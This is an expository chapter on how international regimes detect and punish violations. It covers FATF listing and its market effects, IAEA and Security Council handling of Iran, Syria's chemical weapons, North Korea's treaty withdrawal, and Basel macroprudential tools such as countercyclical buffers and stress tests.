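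Part of the reason is that governments also copy one another's delays. Britain waited partly because it did not know when others would act. Barr fears that the American decision to drop the market-risk floor will encourage other countries to do the same and set off a "race to the bottom". As in the assurance game between two armed rivals, a government may prefer that everyone keep to the standard but be unwilling to do so alone.

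Better detection would do little to solve this problem, because the deviations are already public. Barr could count them in the published proposal, and so can any foreign regulator. A government that objects can do little except criticize, impose extra requirements on American banks in its own territory, or weaken the rules for its own banks.

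## Public lists and market pressure against money laundering

Like the Basel Committee, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no legal power over governments. But it publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses in their controls against money laundering, and banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries as riskier. The listed countries lose business as a result, which gives their governments a reason to change their laws.

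Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. Under the FATF's 40 recommendations, governments should make laundering a crime and require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Similar duties apply to casinos, lawyers and estate agents.

### From questionnaire to ratings

The FATF calls its peer review a mutual evaluation. Its procedures require a country to fill in a questionnaire, at least seven months before assessors visit, on what has changed in its laws and institutions since its last evaluation (FATF, 2024). The FATF also asks other governments how well the country has cooperated with them, for instance in tracing money across borders. The country sees their answers and can respond.

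The assessors study the country's laws before they travel. About four months before the visit, the country sends statistics and case studies to show that its system works. The visit usually takes 13 to 16 working days. Assessors meet government agencies and private firms, and can ask to meet the firms without an official present. Only laws in force by the end of the visit count, so a government cannot improve its rating by promising new ones.

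Assessors then give the country two sets of ratings. They rate it on each recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, and on 11 measures of effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low. If a country had a perfect law against terrorist financing but had never opened a case under it, it would do well on the recommendation and badly on the matching measure of effectiveness. The Basel Committee's comparison of national rules has no equivalent to the effectiveness ratings.

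At least 29 weeks pass between the visit and the plenary, the meeting at which FATF members adopt the report by consensus. In that time, the country comments on two drafts, outside reviewers check that the ratings are consistent with those of other countries, and the country and its assessors meet to discuss remaining disagreements. The report comes with a short list of key actions, which the country normally has three years to complete. The FATF (2022) also shortened the evaluation cycle to six years.

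### From a bad report to the grey list

The FATF refers a country for closer review if its report meets any one of four conditions:

- It is partially compliant or non-compliant on at least 15 recommendations.
- It has one of those two ratings on at least three of six especially important recommendations, such as those on identifying customers and criminalising terrorist financing.
- It has low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 measures, including at least two low ratings.
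- It has low effectiveness on at least six measures.

Under these thresholds, small differences in ratings can determine whether a country is referred. A country with ten moderate ratings and one low rating would escape referral on effectiveness, but one with two substantial, seven moderate and two low ratings would be referred.

The FATF gives priority to its members, most high-income countries, and other countries with more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly cash plus bank deposits). Regional bodies usually continue to supervise the rest, though the FATF can take up their cases at any time.

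A priority country generally has a year, called the observation period, to fix its main problems. If it succeeds, the FATF ends the review without listing it. If not, the FATF draws up an action plan with deadlines and asks the government for a high-level political commitment. Once the government agrees and the plenary adopts the plan, the FATF publicly places the country under "increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list.

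A government that refuses to commit, or makes too little progress, risks being put on the black list. According to *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026), the FATF then asks all countries to apply enhanced due diligence, meaning closer checks on customers and their transactions. In the most serious cases it also asks for countermeasures, such as barring the country's banks from opening branches abroad.

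To leave the grey list, a country has to complete its action plan and then host at least five reviewers, normally for two days. They check that the reforms are in place and that the government intends to keep them.

### How Monaco left the list

Monaco, whose economy relies heavily on banking and property, joined the grey list in June 2024. Its action plan dealt mainly with how actively officials used their powers. The FATF (2026) credits Monaco with sending more requests abroad to trace and seize criminal assets, and with seizing more suspicious property at home. Monaco also gave more resources to judges, prosecutors and its financial intelligence unit, which analyses reports of suspicious transactions.

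In June 2026 the FATF found Monaco's plan substantially complete and called for an on-site assessment. It removed Monaco from its grey list on 30 October. But Monaco stayed on a separate European Union list of high-risk countries (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*), and only a formal decision by the European Commission can change that. Banks in the EU therefore still have a legal reason to check customers from Monaco more closely.

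To complete this plan, Monaco had to show that officials were pursuing cases, so passing laws was not enough. But the plan measured activity rather than the amount of laundering. A country can seize more property by pursuing many small cases while large sums pass through unnoticed, and nobody knows how much money is laundered well enough to tell whether the amount has fallen.

### How a list costs money

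Most of the pressure on grey-listed countries comes from banks and national regulators, who decide for themselves how to react. The FATF does not ask anyone to apply enhanced due diligence to these countries. In October 2026 the US Treasury's financial crime office told American financial institutions to consider the FATF's position on listed countries when they review their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

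Suppose a bank in New York earns $200,000 a year by handling dollar payments for a small foreign bank and spends $120,000 a year on compliance checks, leaving a profit of $80,000. The FATF then lists the foreign bank's country. The New York bank now spends another $60,000 a year on checks and expects to pay, on average, an extra $50,000 a year in fines for payments it should have stopped. It would lose $30,000 a year on the account, so it raises its fees or closes the account.

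The foreign bank's customers may now face slower, more expensive payments. This gives its managers a reason to lobby their government for whatever laws will get the country off the list, even if those laws raise the bank's costs.

The political scientist Julia Morse calls this process unofficial market enforcement in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022). Using interviews and data on when countries changed their laws, Morse found that listed countries were quicker to bring their laws against terrorist financing up to the FATF's standard. The effect was stronger in countries more closely tied to international finance, as one would expect if banks were applying the pressure. But listing also brings diplomatic pressure and technical help, so the banks' effect is hard to isolate. Morse's evidence is also better on whether countries passed laws than on whether they enforced them.

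In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. For a country with a GDP of $50 billion, that would be $3.8 billion. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. To compare listed countries with otherwise similar ones, they used machine learning to select which of many economic and political variables to hold constant.

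The method can adjust only for factors that have been measured. If a corruption scandal frightens investors and also leads to a bad evaluation, some of the money would have left even without the listing. But investors who expect a listing may leave early, which could make the estimate too low. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its exact size.

Market pressure works best on governments that are able to respond to it, and even a heavy cost does not guarantee reform. Haiti agreed to its action plan in June 2021, and by June 2026 every deadline had passed with work unfinished. The FATF acknowledged that Haiti was facing a security crisis.

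### An experiment with anonymous companies

A government can pass the right law and still fail to make businesses obey it. In a field experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this for shell companies, which have no real business of their own. Criminals use them to hold money without revealing their names, so FATF standards call for authorities to be able to find out who really owns a company.

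The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms that form companies for clients, in 182 countries. The baseline email came from a supposed customer in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the international rules, or offered extra money for secrecy. They assigned the versions at random, so they could attribute systematic differences in the replies to the wording of the emails.

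In 48 percent of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any identity documents. If each reply had an independent 22 percent chance of coming from a firm that asked for no documents, a criminal would have a 71 percent chance of finding at least one such firm among five replies and a 92 percent chance among ten. Moderately good compliance is therefore a weak defence, because a criminal needs only one careless firm.

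Mentioning the rules did not make firms more careful, and offering to pay extra made them less careful. Firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain did worse than firms in both tax havens and poorer countries.

The havens may have been more careful because a public list had already put pressure on them. The FATF's first blacklist, in 2000, included the Cayman Islands and several other offshore centres but no large Western economy. This explanation fits Morse's account, but the experiment did not test it. The havens may also have been more careful because they depend more on their reputations.

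Some firms that didn't ask for a passport in their first reply might have asked for one before completing a sale. The researchers also sent their emails before the FATF adopted its 2013 method, which added separate ratings for effectiveness. The percentages may therefore be out of date, but they show why evaluators need to look beyond the text of a law.

### The lists in late 2026

The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 countries and territories in June. In October the FATF removed Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The American notice of the changes listed no additions, so 18 remain.

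| List | Countries and territories | What the FATF asks of others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Iran, North Korea | Countermeasures |
| Black | Myanmar | Enhanced due diligence |
| Grey | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Consider the FATF's findings when judging risk |

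The FATF does not always carry out its threats on time. A notice from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) relayed the FATF's warning that it would consider countermeasures against Myanmar if the country made no further progress by June, but in October the FATF was still asking only for enhanced due diligence. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that the FATF also kept Vietnam on the grey list and warned it about slow reform.

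### Harm to poor countries and charities

Listing can hurt people who have nothing to do with laundering. Banks close small accounts first. In the New York bank example, a foreign bank that brought in $2 million a year would have kept its account, because the same extra checks would have cost only a small part of that income. Small banks in poor countries may have few alternatives when they lose an account. Migrants who send money home and charities that pay local staff also depend on these accounts.

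The FATF replies that its standards do not call for cutting off whole classes of customers. It asks countries not to disrupt or discourage remittances, humanitarian aid or legitimate charities. In June 2026 it changed its recommendation on sanctions against terrorists so that these sanctions do not block humanitarian aid, in line with exemptions the UN Security Council had already adopted.

The FATF has also made its procedures easier on the poorest countries. A country that the UN classes as least developed normally gets two years of observation instead of one. If FATF reviewers agree that it poses no significant risk, it can avoid active review.

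These changes should keep some poor countries off the list, but they do less for those already on it. The FATF can advise banks to judge each customer separately, but it cannot make a bank keep an unprofitable account. Reporting is also a burden. The trade publication AML Intelligence points out that the officials who have to carry out reforms often have to write the reports about them too. It also criticises the FATF for being unclear, in the previous round of evaluations, about how much progress would keep a country off the list.

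### Do powerful members escape?

None of the 21 places on the two lists is a member of the FATF, though the British Virgin Islands is a territory of one. On paper, the rules are stricter for members, since the FATF gives them priority however small their financial sectors are. It has listed some members, including South Africa, which left the grey list in October 2025, according to Interfax's *FATF leaves Russia's status unchanged* (2025). However, it has never listed a member of the Group of Seven.

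Rich countries may get better ratings simply because they have more investigators and better-funded courts. But the thresholds also help a country whose failings are concentrated in one area. The recommendation on company ownership is not among the six especially important ones, so a country could fail it completely and still stay off the list if its other ratings were good. It would face closer follow-up, but banks abroad are less likely to notice that than a listing. The shell-company experiment suggests that some rich countries might have deserved to fail this recommendation completely.

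Members also make the final decisions, because the plenary has to approve any listing. The FATF has tried to give non-members more of a voice, for example by letting Jamaica and Nigeria take part as guests. Experts from the regional bodies help lead the groups that review listed countries, which gives non-members some influence over the reviews.

Russia's case shows how hard it is to use the list against a major power. The FATF suspended Russia's membership after the invasion of Ukraine and has kept the suspension in place, but Ukraine has also pressed for Russia to be blacklisted. According to O'Donoghue's *Russia avoids FATF's 'blacklist' despite Ukraine pressure*, a plenary in October 2024 discussed Ukraine's proposal but did not adopt it. The FATF instead repeated a warning to all countries to watch for attempts to evade measures against Russia, as Ukrinform's *Russia not added to FATF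 'blacklist' again; membership remains suspended* reports.

One reason not to blacklist Russia is that the list is supposed to reflect a country's controls on illicit finance, and banks might trust it less if they thought members were using it to punish a war. But the procedures do allow a member to nominate a country for review without waiting for a new evaluation, for instance because it consistently fails to cooperate with foreign investigators. The larger obstacle is that a public listing requires consensus, so Russia needs only enough friends in the plenary to prevent one. Western sanctions already restrict many dealings with Russian banks, so a blacklisting would matter most in countries that have not joined the sanctions, and their governments have the least reason to support it.

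## Judging violations and imposing sanctions

Under treaty systems, violators can face more than a public listing. The UN Security Council can order every UN member to freeze a violator's assets or stop selling it arms. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such an order, so a violator allied with one of them may expect to escape sanctions.

### How certain punishment has to be

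Suppose cheating gains a government *G* if nobody notices and costs it *L* if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating brings an average of

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

Complying is the better choice when this is below zero, which means

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If the penalty is four times the gain, a detection chance above 20 percent deters cheating. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must exceed 90 percent. The one-in-three threshold in the earlier prisoner's dilemma comes from the same formula, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 2.

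Few inspection systems could promise to catch 90 percent of cheating, so an agreement on a very tempting weapon needs heavy penalties. Other states also have to be willing to impose them. Suppose a cheater who is caught keeps its gain unless they agree to punish it, and the chance that they agree is *s*. The condition becomes

*p* × *s* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If the penalty for a violation is four times the gain, deterrence requires a 20 percent chance of detection when punishment is certain, and a 40 percent chance when only half of detected violations are punished. If 20 percent or fewer are punished, even perfect detection is not enough.

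A reward for complying works like an extra penalty if the state loses it when caught violating. If the gain from violating is 9 and the penalty is 1, adding a reward worth 5 lowers the chance of detection needed to deter a violation from 90 to 60 percent. But the reward gives a government no reason to comply if it expects to lose the reward whatever it does.

No government knows these numbers exactly, and leaders who think a weapon will keep them in power may accept almost any penalty.

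### Who decides that a state has cheated

After IAEA inspectors report a problem, the agency's Board has to decide whether it amounts to non-compliance, a term with no agreed definition. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that the term means a breach serious enough to defeat the purpose of the safeguards agreement. A clerical mistake would not qualify, but refusing to cooperate with inspectors could.

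Safeguards agreements let the IAEA's Board report a state when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. The Board does not have to prove that the state is building a bomb, because inspectors are unlikely ever to find one. Carlson thinks the Board still needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not. It should also investigate any reasonable explanation that the state offers.

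Under the IAEA's statute, its Board of Governors can find a country in noncompliance by a simple majority of the members voting, so no country can block a finding alone. Carlson counted six states that the Board had reported to the Security Council by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The Syrian case was about a suspected nuclear reactor, not chemical weapons.

The Security Council has 15 members. A resolution needs nine votes, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of each veto to debate it, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The debate may embarrass the country responsible, but it cannot overturn the veto.

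### Iran's first referral

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed a secret uranium enrichment plant, and inspectors then found that Iran had hidden nuclear work from the IAEA for many years. The Board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006.

The UN Security Council first told Iran to stop enriching uranium and cooperate with inspectors. When Iran refused, the Council imposed sanctions and tightened them several times up to 2010. Russia and China voted for all of these resolutions.

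Iran continued to build centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and had about 19,000 by 2013. By then the United States and the European Union had added much harsher sanctions of their own on Iranian oil and banks. That year Iranians elected a president who had promised to get sanctions lifted, and his government soon agreed to an interim deal. Although the sanctions had not stopped the programme, the other powers could offer relief from them in exchange for limits on it.

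### The 2015 deal and the automatic return of sanctions

Iran reached a full agreement in 2015 with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep no more than 300 kg of it, a small fraction of its existing stock. In return, the other parties lifted most of the sanctions on its nuclear programme. Inspectors could also monitor centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, which ordinary safeguards cover in less detail.

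The 2015 Iran nuclear deal set a time limit for disputes over access to undeclared sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to reach an agreement. If they failed, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the American and European members could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

Critics objected that 24 days would give Iran time to clean up a site. Uranium is hard to remove completely, and inspectors have found particles of it at Iranian sites that showed signs of extensive cleaning. But some weapons work, such as computer modelling or tests of ordinary explosives, involves no uranium.

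The negotiators also found a way around the veto, called snapback, which the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* explains. If a party complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not protect Iran from the sanctions.

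*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* discusses a broader version of the idea, in which the Council would adopt general resolutions in advance, and these would affect only states in breach of their commitments. Permanent members might accept such a rule more easily before they know which of their allies it will hurt.

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump objected that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Iran had lost most of the reward for complying while it was still doing so, and in 2019 it began to exceed the limits. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent typical of weapons.

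### The 2025 finding and the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran non-compliant. The resolution, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerned much older activities. Inspectors had found traces of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared, and concluded that three of them had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. At Turquzabad, one of the undeclared places, Iran had stored unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from 2009 until 2018 and then moved it, and the agency did not know where.

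The Board based its decision on Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019, and added that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Nineteen of the 35 members voted in favour. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 members abstained, according to the German broadcaster DW. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site.

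The Board postponed its report to the Security Council to give Iran time to cooperate. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in, both before the Council had received the case.

Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They also ended the inspectors' access to those plants, and Iran has not disclosed what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The attack probably set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but it left the rest of the world knowing less about its existing stockpile.

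### Sanctions return, but nobody monitors them

In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback. Their right to do so would end in October, when the Council resolution behind it expired. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the nine votes it needed, according to The Independent. The sanctions returned on 27 September. They include an arms embargo, restrictions on ballistic missiles, travel bans and asset freezes.

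Russia and China deny that this happened. They maintain that the European governments never validly triggered the mechanism and that the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme ended when the resolution expired. The UN Secretariat and most of the Council's members treat the sanctions as binding.

Snapback allowed the sanctions to be restored without a veto, but later decisions could still be vetoed. In September 2026 the United States proposed extending the mandate of a panel of experts that monitors sanctions violations by a year, which required a new resolution. Eleven Security Council members voted for the resolution, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The American delegation accused them of trying to suppress reports about their own dealings. The United States then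 turned to finding a chair for the committee that oversees the sanctions.

### Iran's second referral

The Board took almost 15 months to report its 2025 finding to the Council, compared with less than five months in 2005–06. The four Western governments behind the referral defended it in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They argued that the statute makes reporting mandatory and that the Board had put it off at meeting after meeting without getting better cooperation.

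Pressure had not worked either. In November 2025 the Board urged Iran to apply safeguards fully and give information about its uranium. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspectors would return to the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The war was still going on when the Board voted for the referral on 9 September. Iran's ambassador said the fighting made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". Its deputy foreign minister complained that Western governments had attacked the sites, disrupted verification, and then used the disruption as a pretext, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

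On 27 October, the UN Security Council discussed the IAEA's referral of Iran. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. In 2006, both countries were willing to punish Iran. The IAEA followed the same procedure both times, but relations between the Council's permanent members had changed.

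By mid-November, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. In the previous quarter, they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. The last known stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent was 440.9 kg, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If all of it is at 60 percent, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors would normally verify such material every month, but they have been unable to do so for about 17 months.

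Iran has an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the agency does not know exactly where. Iran disclosed the plant shortly before the 2025 strikes, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the strikes began.

Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and asked the agency to keep its findings confidential. Western governments, citing the IAEA's Director General, replied that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

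Iran's fear of attack is reasonable, since the United States and Israel have bombed it in two successive years. Iran has also refused to send updated reports on its material. Sending them would not require a visit, so danger at the sites does not explain this refusal, but an enemy could use the reports to choose targets. This is an extreme case of the conflict between monitoring and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

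### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's government and threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then agreed with the United States that Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its stockpile. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014, while the civil war continued.

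Removing so much in nine months was a large achievement, and Syria would probably not have agreed to it without the threat of force. But Syria's declaration was incomplete. The government kept some weapons and continued to use sarin, as well as chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that the convention bans only as a weapon.

At first, OPCW investigators had authority to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team that could name the culprits. The team blamed Syria's government for several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. That November, Russia vetoed resolutions to extend the team's mandate.

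OPCW members could act without the UN Security Council because decisions at their conference need a two-thirds majority and no state has a veto. In June 2018 they voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself. By April 2021 its new Investigation and Identification Team had found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out four chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018.

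The OPCW had also given Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used in three of these attacks and the places where it made and stored them. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote and hold office in the organisation. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) notes that no member had faced this penalty before.

The attribution team established responsibility in a way that Russia could dispute but not suppress. But the penalty was very small for a government that was fighting to survive and had already endured American air strikes over its chemical attacks. Assad did not hand over the hidden weapons while in power.

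Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened undeclared sites to inspectors. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. On 9 July its Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights and approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stock at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus, including ingredients for a nerve agent. The Council decided by consensus, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), a report from Syria's state news agency.

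The new government could also hope for larger rewards. A day earlier, Trump had said he would take Syria off the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, as i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports. The new government also had little reason to protect Assad's secrets, so its cooperation is weak evidence of whether the suspension worked.

### North Korea leaves the treaty

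A state can also respond to an accusation by leaving the treaty. The NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA requested the special inspection of its suspected waste sites, but suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

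The rewards held back North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years, but the agreement broke down in 2002, when the United States accused the country of secretly working to enrich uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council has imposed sanctions since 2006, but North Korea has kept its weapons, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored those sanctions.

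Withdrawal from the NPT does not excuse earlier violations, but it ends the legal basis for most inspections. Governments that want to press Iran harder have to consider the risk that it will withdraw. Iran is still in the treaty and says it will resume full safeguards when conditions allow.

### Do violators need help or punishment?

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states seldom break treaties deliberately. More often, the wording is unclear, the government lacks the money or expertise to comply, or the necessary changes take longer than expected. Sanctions do not solve these problems, and they are expensive for the countries that impose them, which tend to use them rarely and unevenly. The Chayeses therefore favoured what they called management: regular reporting, talks to settle disputes, technical help and persistent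 persuasion.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states usually comply, but thought this might be because most treaties require little. If a country plans to build 100 missiles and signs a treaty that allows 100, it will comply without any threat of punishment, but if the treaty allows only 50, the country has something to gain by cheating.

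Downs and his colleagues call this second treaty deeper, because it makes states depart further from what they would have done without it. In the deterrence formula, a deeper treaty usually means a larger *G*, so deterring violations requires better detection or a heavier penalty. A high rate of compliance with shallow treaties is therefore poor evidence that deep ones can work without enforcement.

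Iran's conduct before 2025 fits this argument better than it fits the Chayeses'. Iran cleaned up sites and gave false explanations, which takes skill and planning, so a lack of capacity does not explain its conduct well. One dispute does concern the rules. Iran stopped applying the requirement to give early notice of new nuclear plants, and the IAEA insists that a state cannot drop this duty on its own. But Iran knew the agency's position, so a clearer text might not have changed its behaviour.

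The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is harder to classify. It was deep, since Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and gave up most of its enriched uranium, and it was backed by the threat that sanctions would snap back. But it also used methods that the Chayeses recommend, including a commission for disputes and close monitoring. Iran kept to the main limits for more than three years, including a year after the United States left. Later punishment has achieved less. Iran has given inspectors less access since sanctions returned, though two bombing campaigns make it impossible to isolate the effect of the sanctions.

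In Syria, each theory fits a different government. Assad's government hid weapons and used them, and more training or advice would not have changed its mind. The present government appears willing to comply but needs outside experts to help find and destroy what Assad left behind. North Korea also acted deliberately, and neither rewards nor sanctions permanently stopped it.

These cases are not a fair sample of all violations, because governments take only the gravest ones to the Security Council, and those are the most likely to be deliberate. The Chayeses may still be right about the far more numerous minor failures, such as a small state that submits its nuclear accounts late because nobody there knows how to prepare them. Their advice is much less useful against a government that wants the weapon. Downs and his colleagues explain that problem better, but their remedy depends on a Security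 Council that often cannot agree on punishment.

Two of the six states that the IAEA Board reported to the Security Council had already chosen to cooperate. Romania's new leaders revealed nuclear work by the communist government they had replaced. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year. The Board reported both cases for information and did not ask the Council to punish either country.

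In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had made the deal. North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

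## Safeguards against risks to the whole financial system

Sanctions punish governments that deliberately break rules, but a system can also fail while most of its members follow the rules. Many of the banks that collapsed or needed rescue in 2008 had reported more capital than regulators required.

### Why banks that looked safe failed together

Before 2008, supervisors applied capital rules to each bank separately. The rules gave low risk weights to mortgage securities with high credit ratings, so banks in many countries bought them, often with short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew. When American house prices fell, these banks lost money on the same assets at the same time.

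Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, including $30 billion of mortgage securities, and wants to keep its capital at 5 percent of assets, or $5 billion. If the securities lose 5 percent of their value, the bank loses $1.5 billion. Its remaining $3.5 billion of capital is enough for only $70 billion of assets, so it has to sell $28.5 billion of assets, which equals the value of all its remaining mortgage securities.

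One bank could probably find buyers, but if twenty banks in the same position sell at once, they offer $570 billion of securities when many of the usual buyers are selling too. Another price fall of about 12 percent would wipe out the rest of their capital. Each bank's decision to sell is sensible, and a supervisor who looked at that bank alone would have no reason to object.

Tools against this danger are called macroprudential, because they protect the stability of the whole financial system, not of one bank.

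### A buffer that grows in a boom

Banking crises often follow credit booms. Basel III therefore includes a countercyclical buffer, which is extra common equity that national authorities can demand during a boom and release when trouble starts.

The Basel Committee's guide for setting the buffer starts from the credit gap. This is private credit as a percentage of GDP, minus its long-run trend. The guide suggests no buffer for a gap of 2 points or less, and 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets for a gap of 10 points or more. In between,

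buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

If credit is 156 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 6 points and the guide suggests adding 1.25 percentage points to the capital requirement. The bank in the earlier Basel example had $5.6 billion of common equity and, under the standard weights, $70 billion of risk-weighted assets. Its requirement would rise from 7 to 8.25 percent of those assets, or about $5.8 billion, so it would have to raise capital, lend less or limit its dividends.

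Each country sets the buffer rate for loans made on its territory, and foreign supervisors agree to apply that rate, up to 2.5 percent, to their banks' loans there. If a foreign bank makes 40 percent of its loans in a country with a 1.25 percent buffer and the rest in countries without one, it needs a buffer of 0.5 percent. This makes it easier for a country to act alone, because foreign banks cannot use laxer rules at home to undercut that country's banks.

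Authorities have to consider the guide but can set a different rate. They need this discretion because the gap can mislead them. Edge and Meisenzahl, in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (2011), found that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because the trend is hard to estimate at the end of a series. After a crash, the estimated trend can also stay high for years, which hides the start of a new boom.

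Britain cut its countercyclical capital buffer rate from 1 percent to zero in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending during the pandemic. It then raised the rate to 2 percent by July 2023, although credit was below its trend. As of 2025, the United States had never raised its rate above zero. Officials with discretion can override a misleading signal, but they can also do nothing during a boom, when restraining lending is likely to be unpopular.

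### Surcharges and stress tests

A very large bank does more damage when it fails than a small one does, so the largest banks need more capital. The Basel Committee's method scores them on their size, their links to other financial firms, their cross-border business, their complexity, and how hard it would be to replace their services. A bank with 3 percent of the measured activity in every category scores 300 points and must hold extra capital equal to 1.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. This surcharge ranges from 1 to 3.5 percent, and the Financial Stability Board publishes the list of banks subject to it each year.

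The surcharge gives a bank a reason to become less important to the system, or just to look less important on the day regulators measure it. In *Window Dressing Systemic Importance* (2020), Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik found that European banks subject to the scoring reduced some activities at the end of the year, when the figures used for the scoring were recorded.

Supervisors also run stress tests, in which they invent a severe recession and estimate what each bank would lose. Suppose the $100 billion bank loses 2 percent of its $40 billion of mortgages and 5 percent of its $50 billion of company loans, and earns $1 billion from its other business. Its common equity falls by $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion, or 4.7 percent of risk-weighted assets, just above the 4.5 percent minimum. If it lost 6 percent of the company loans instead, the ratio would fall to 4 percent and the bank would fail the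 test.

In 2009 American regulators tested 19 large banks in this way and told ten of them to add a total of about $75 billion in capital. The results depend heavily on the scenario. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed low interest rates, but rates rose sharply that year. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet required to take the test, which would have missed its main weakness anyway.

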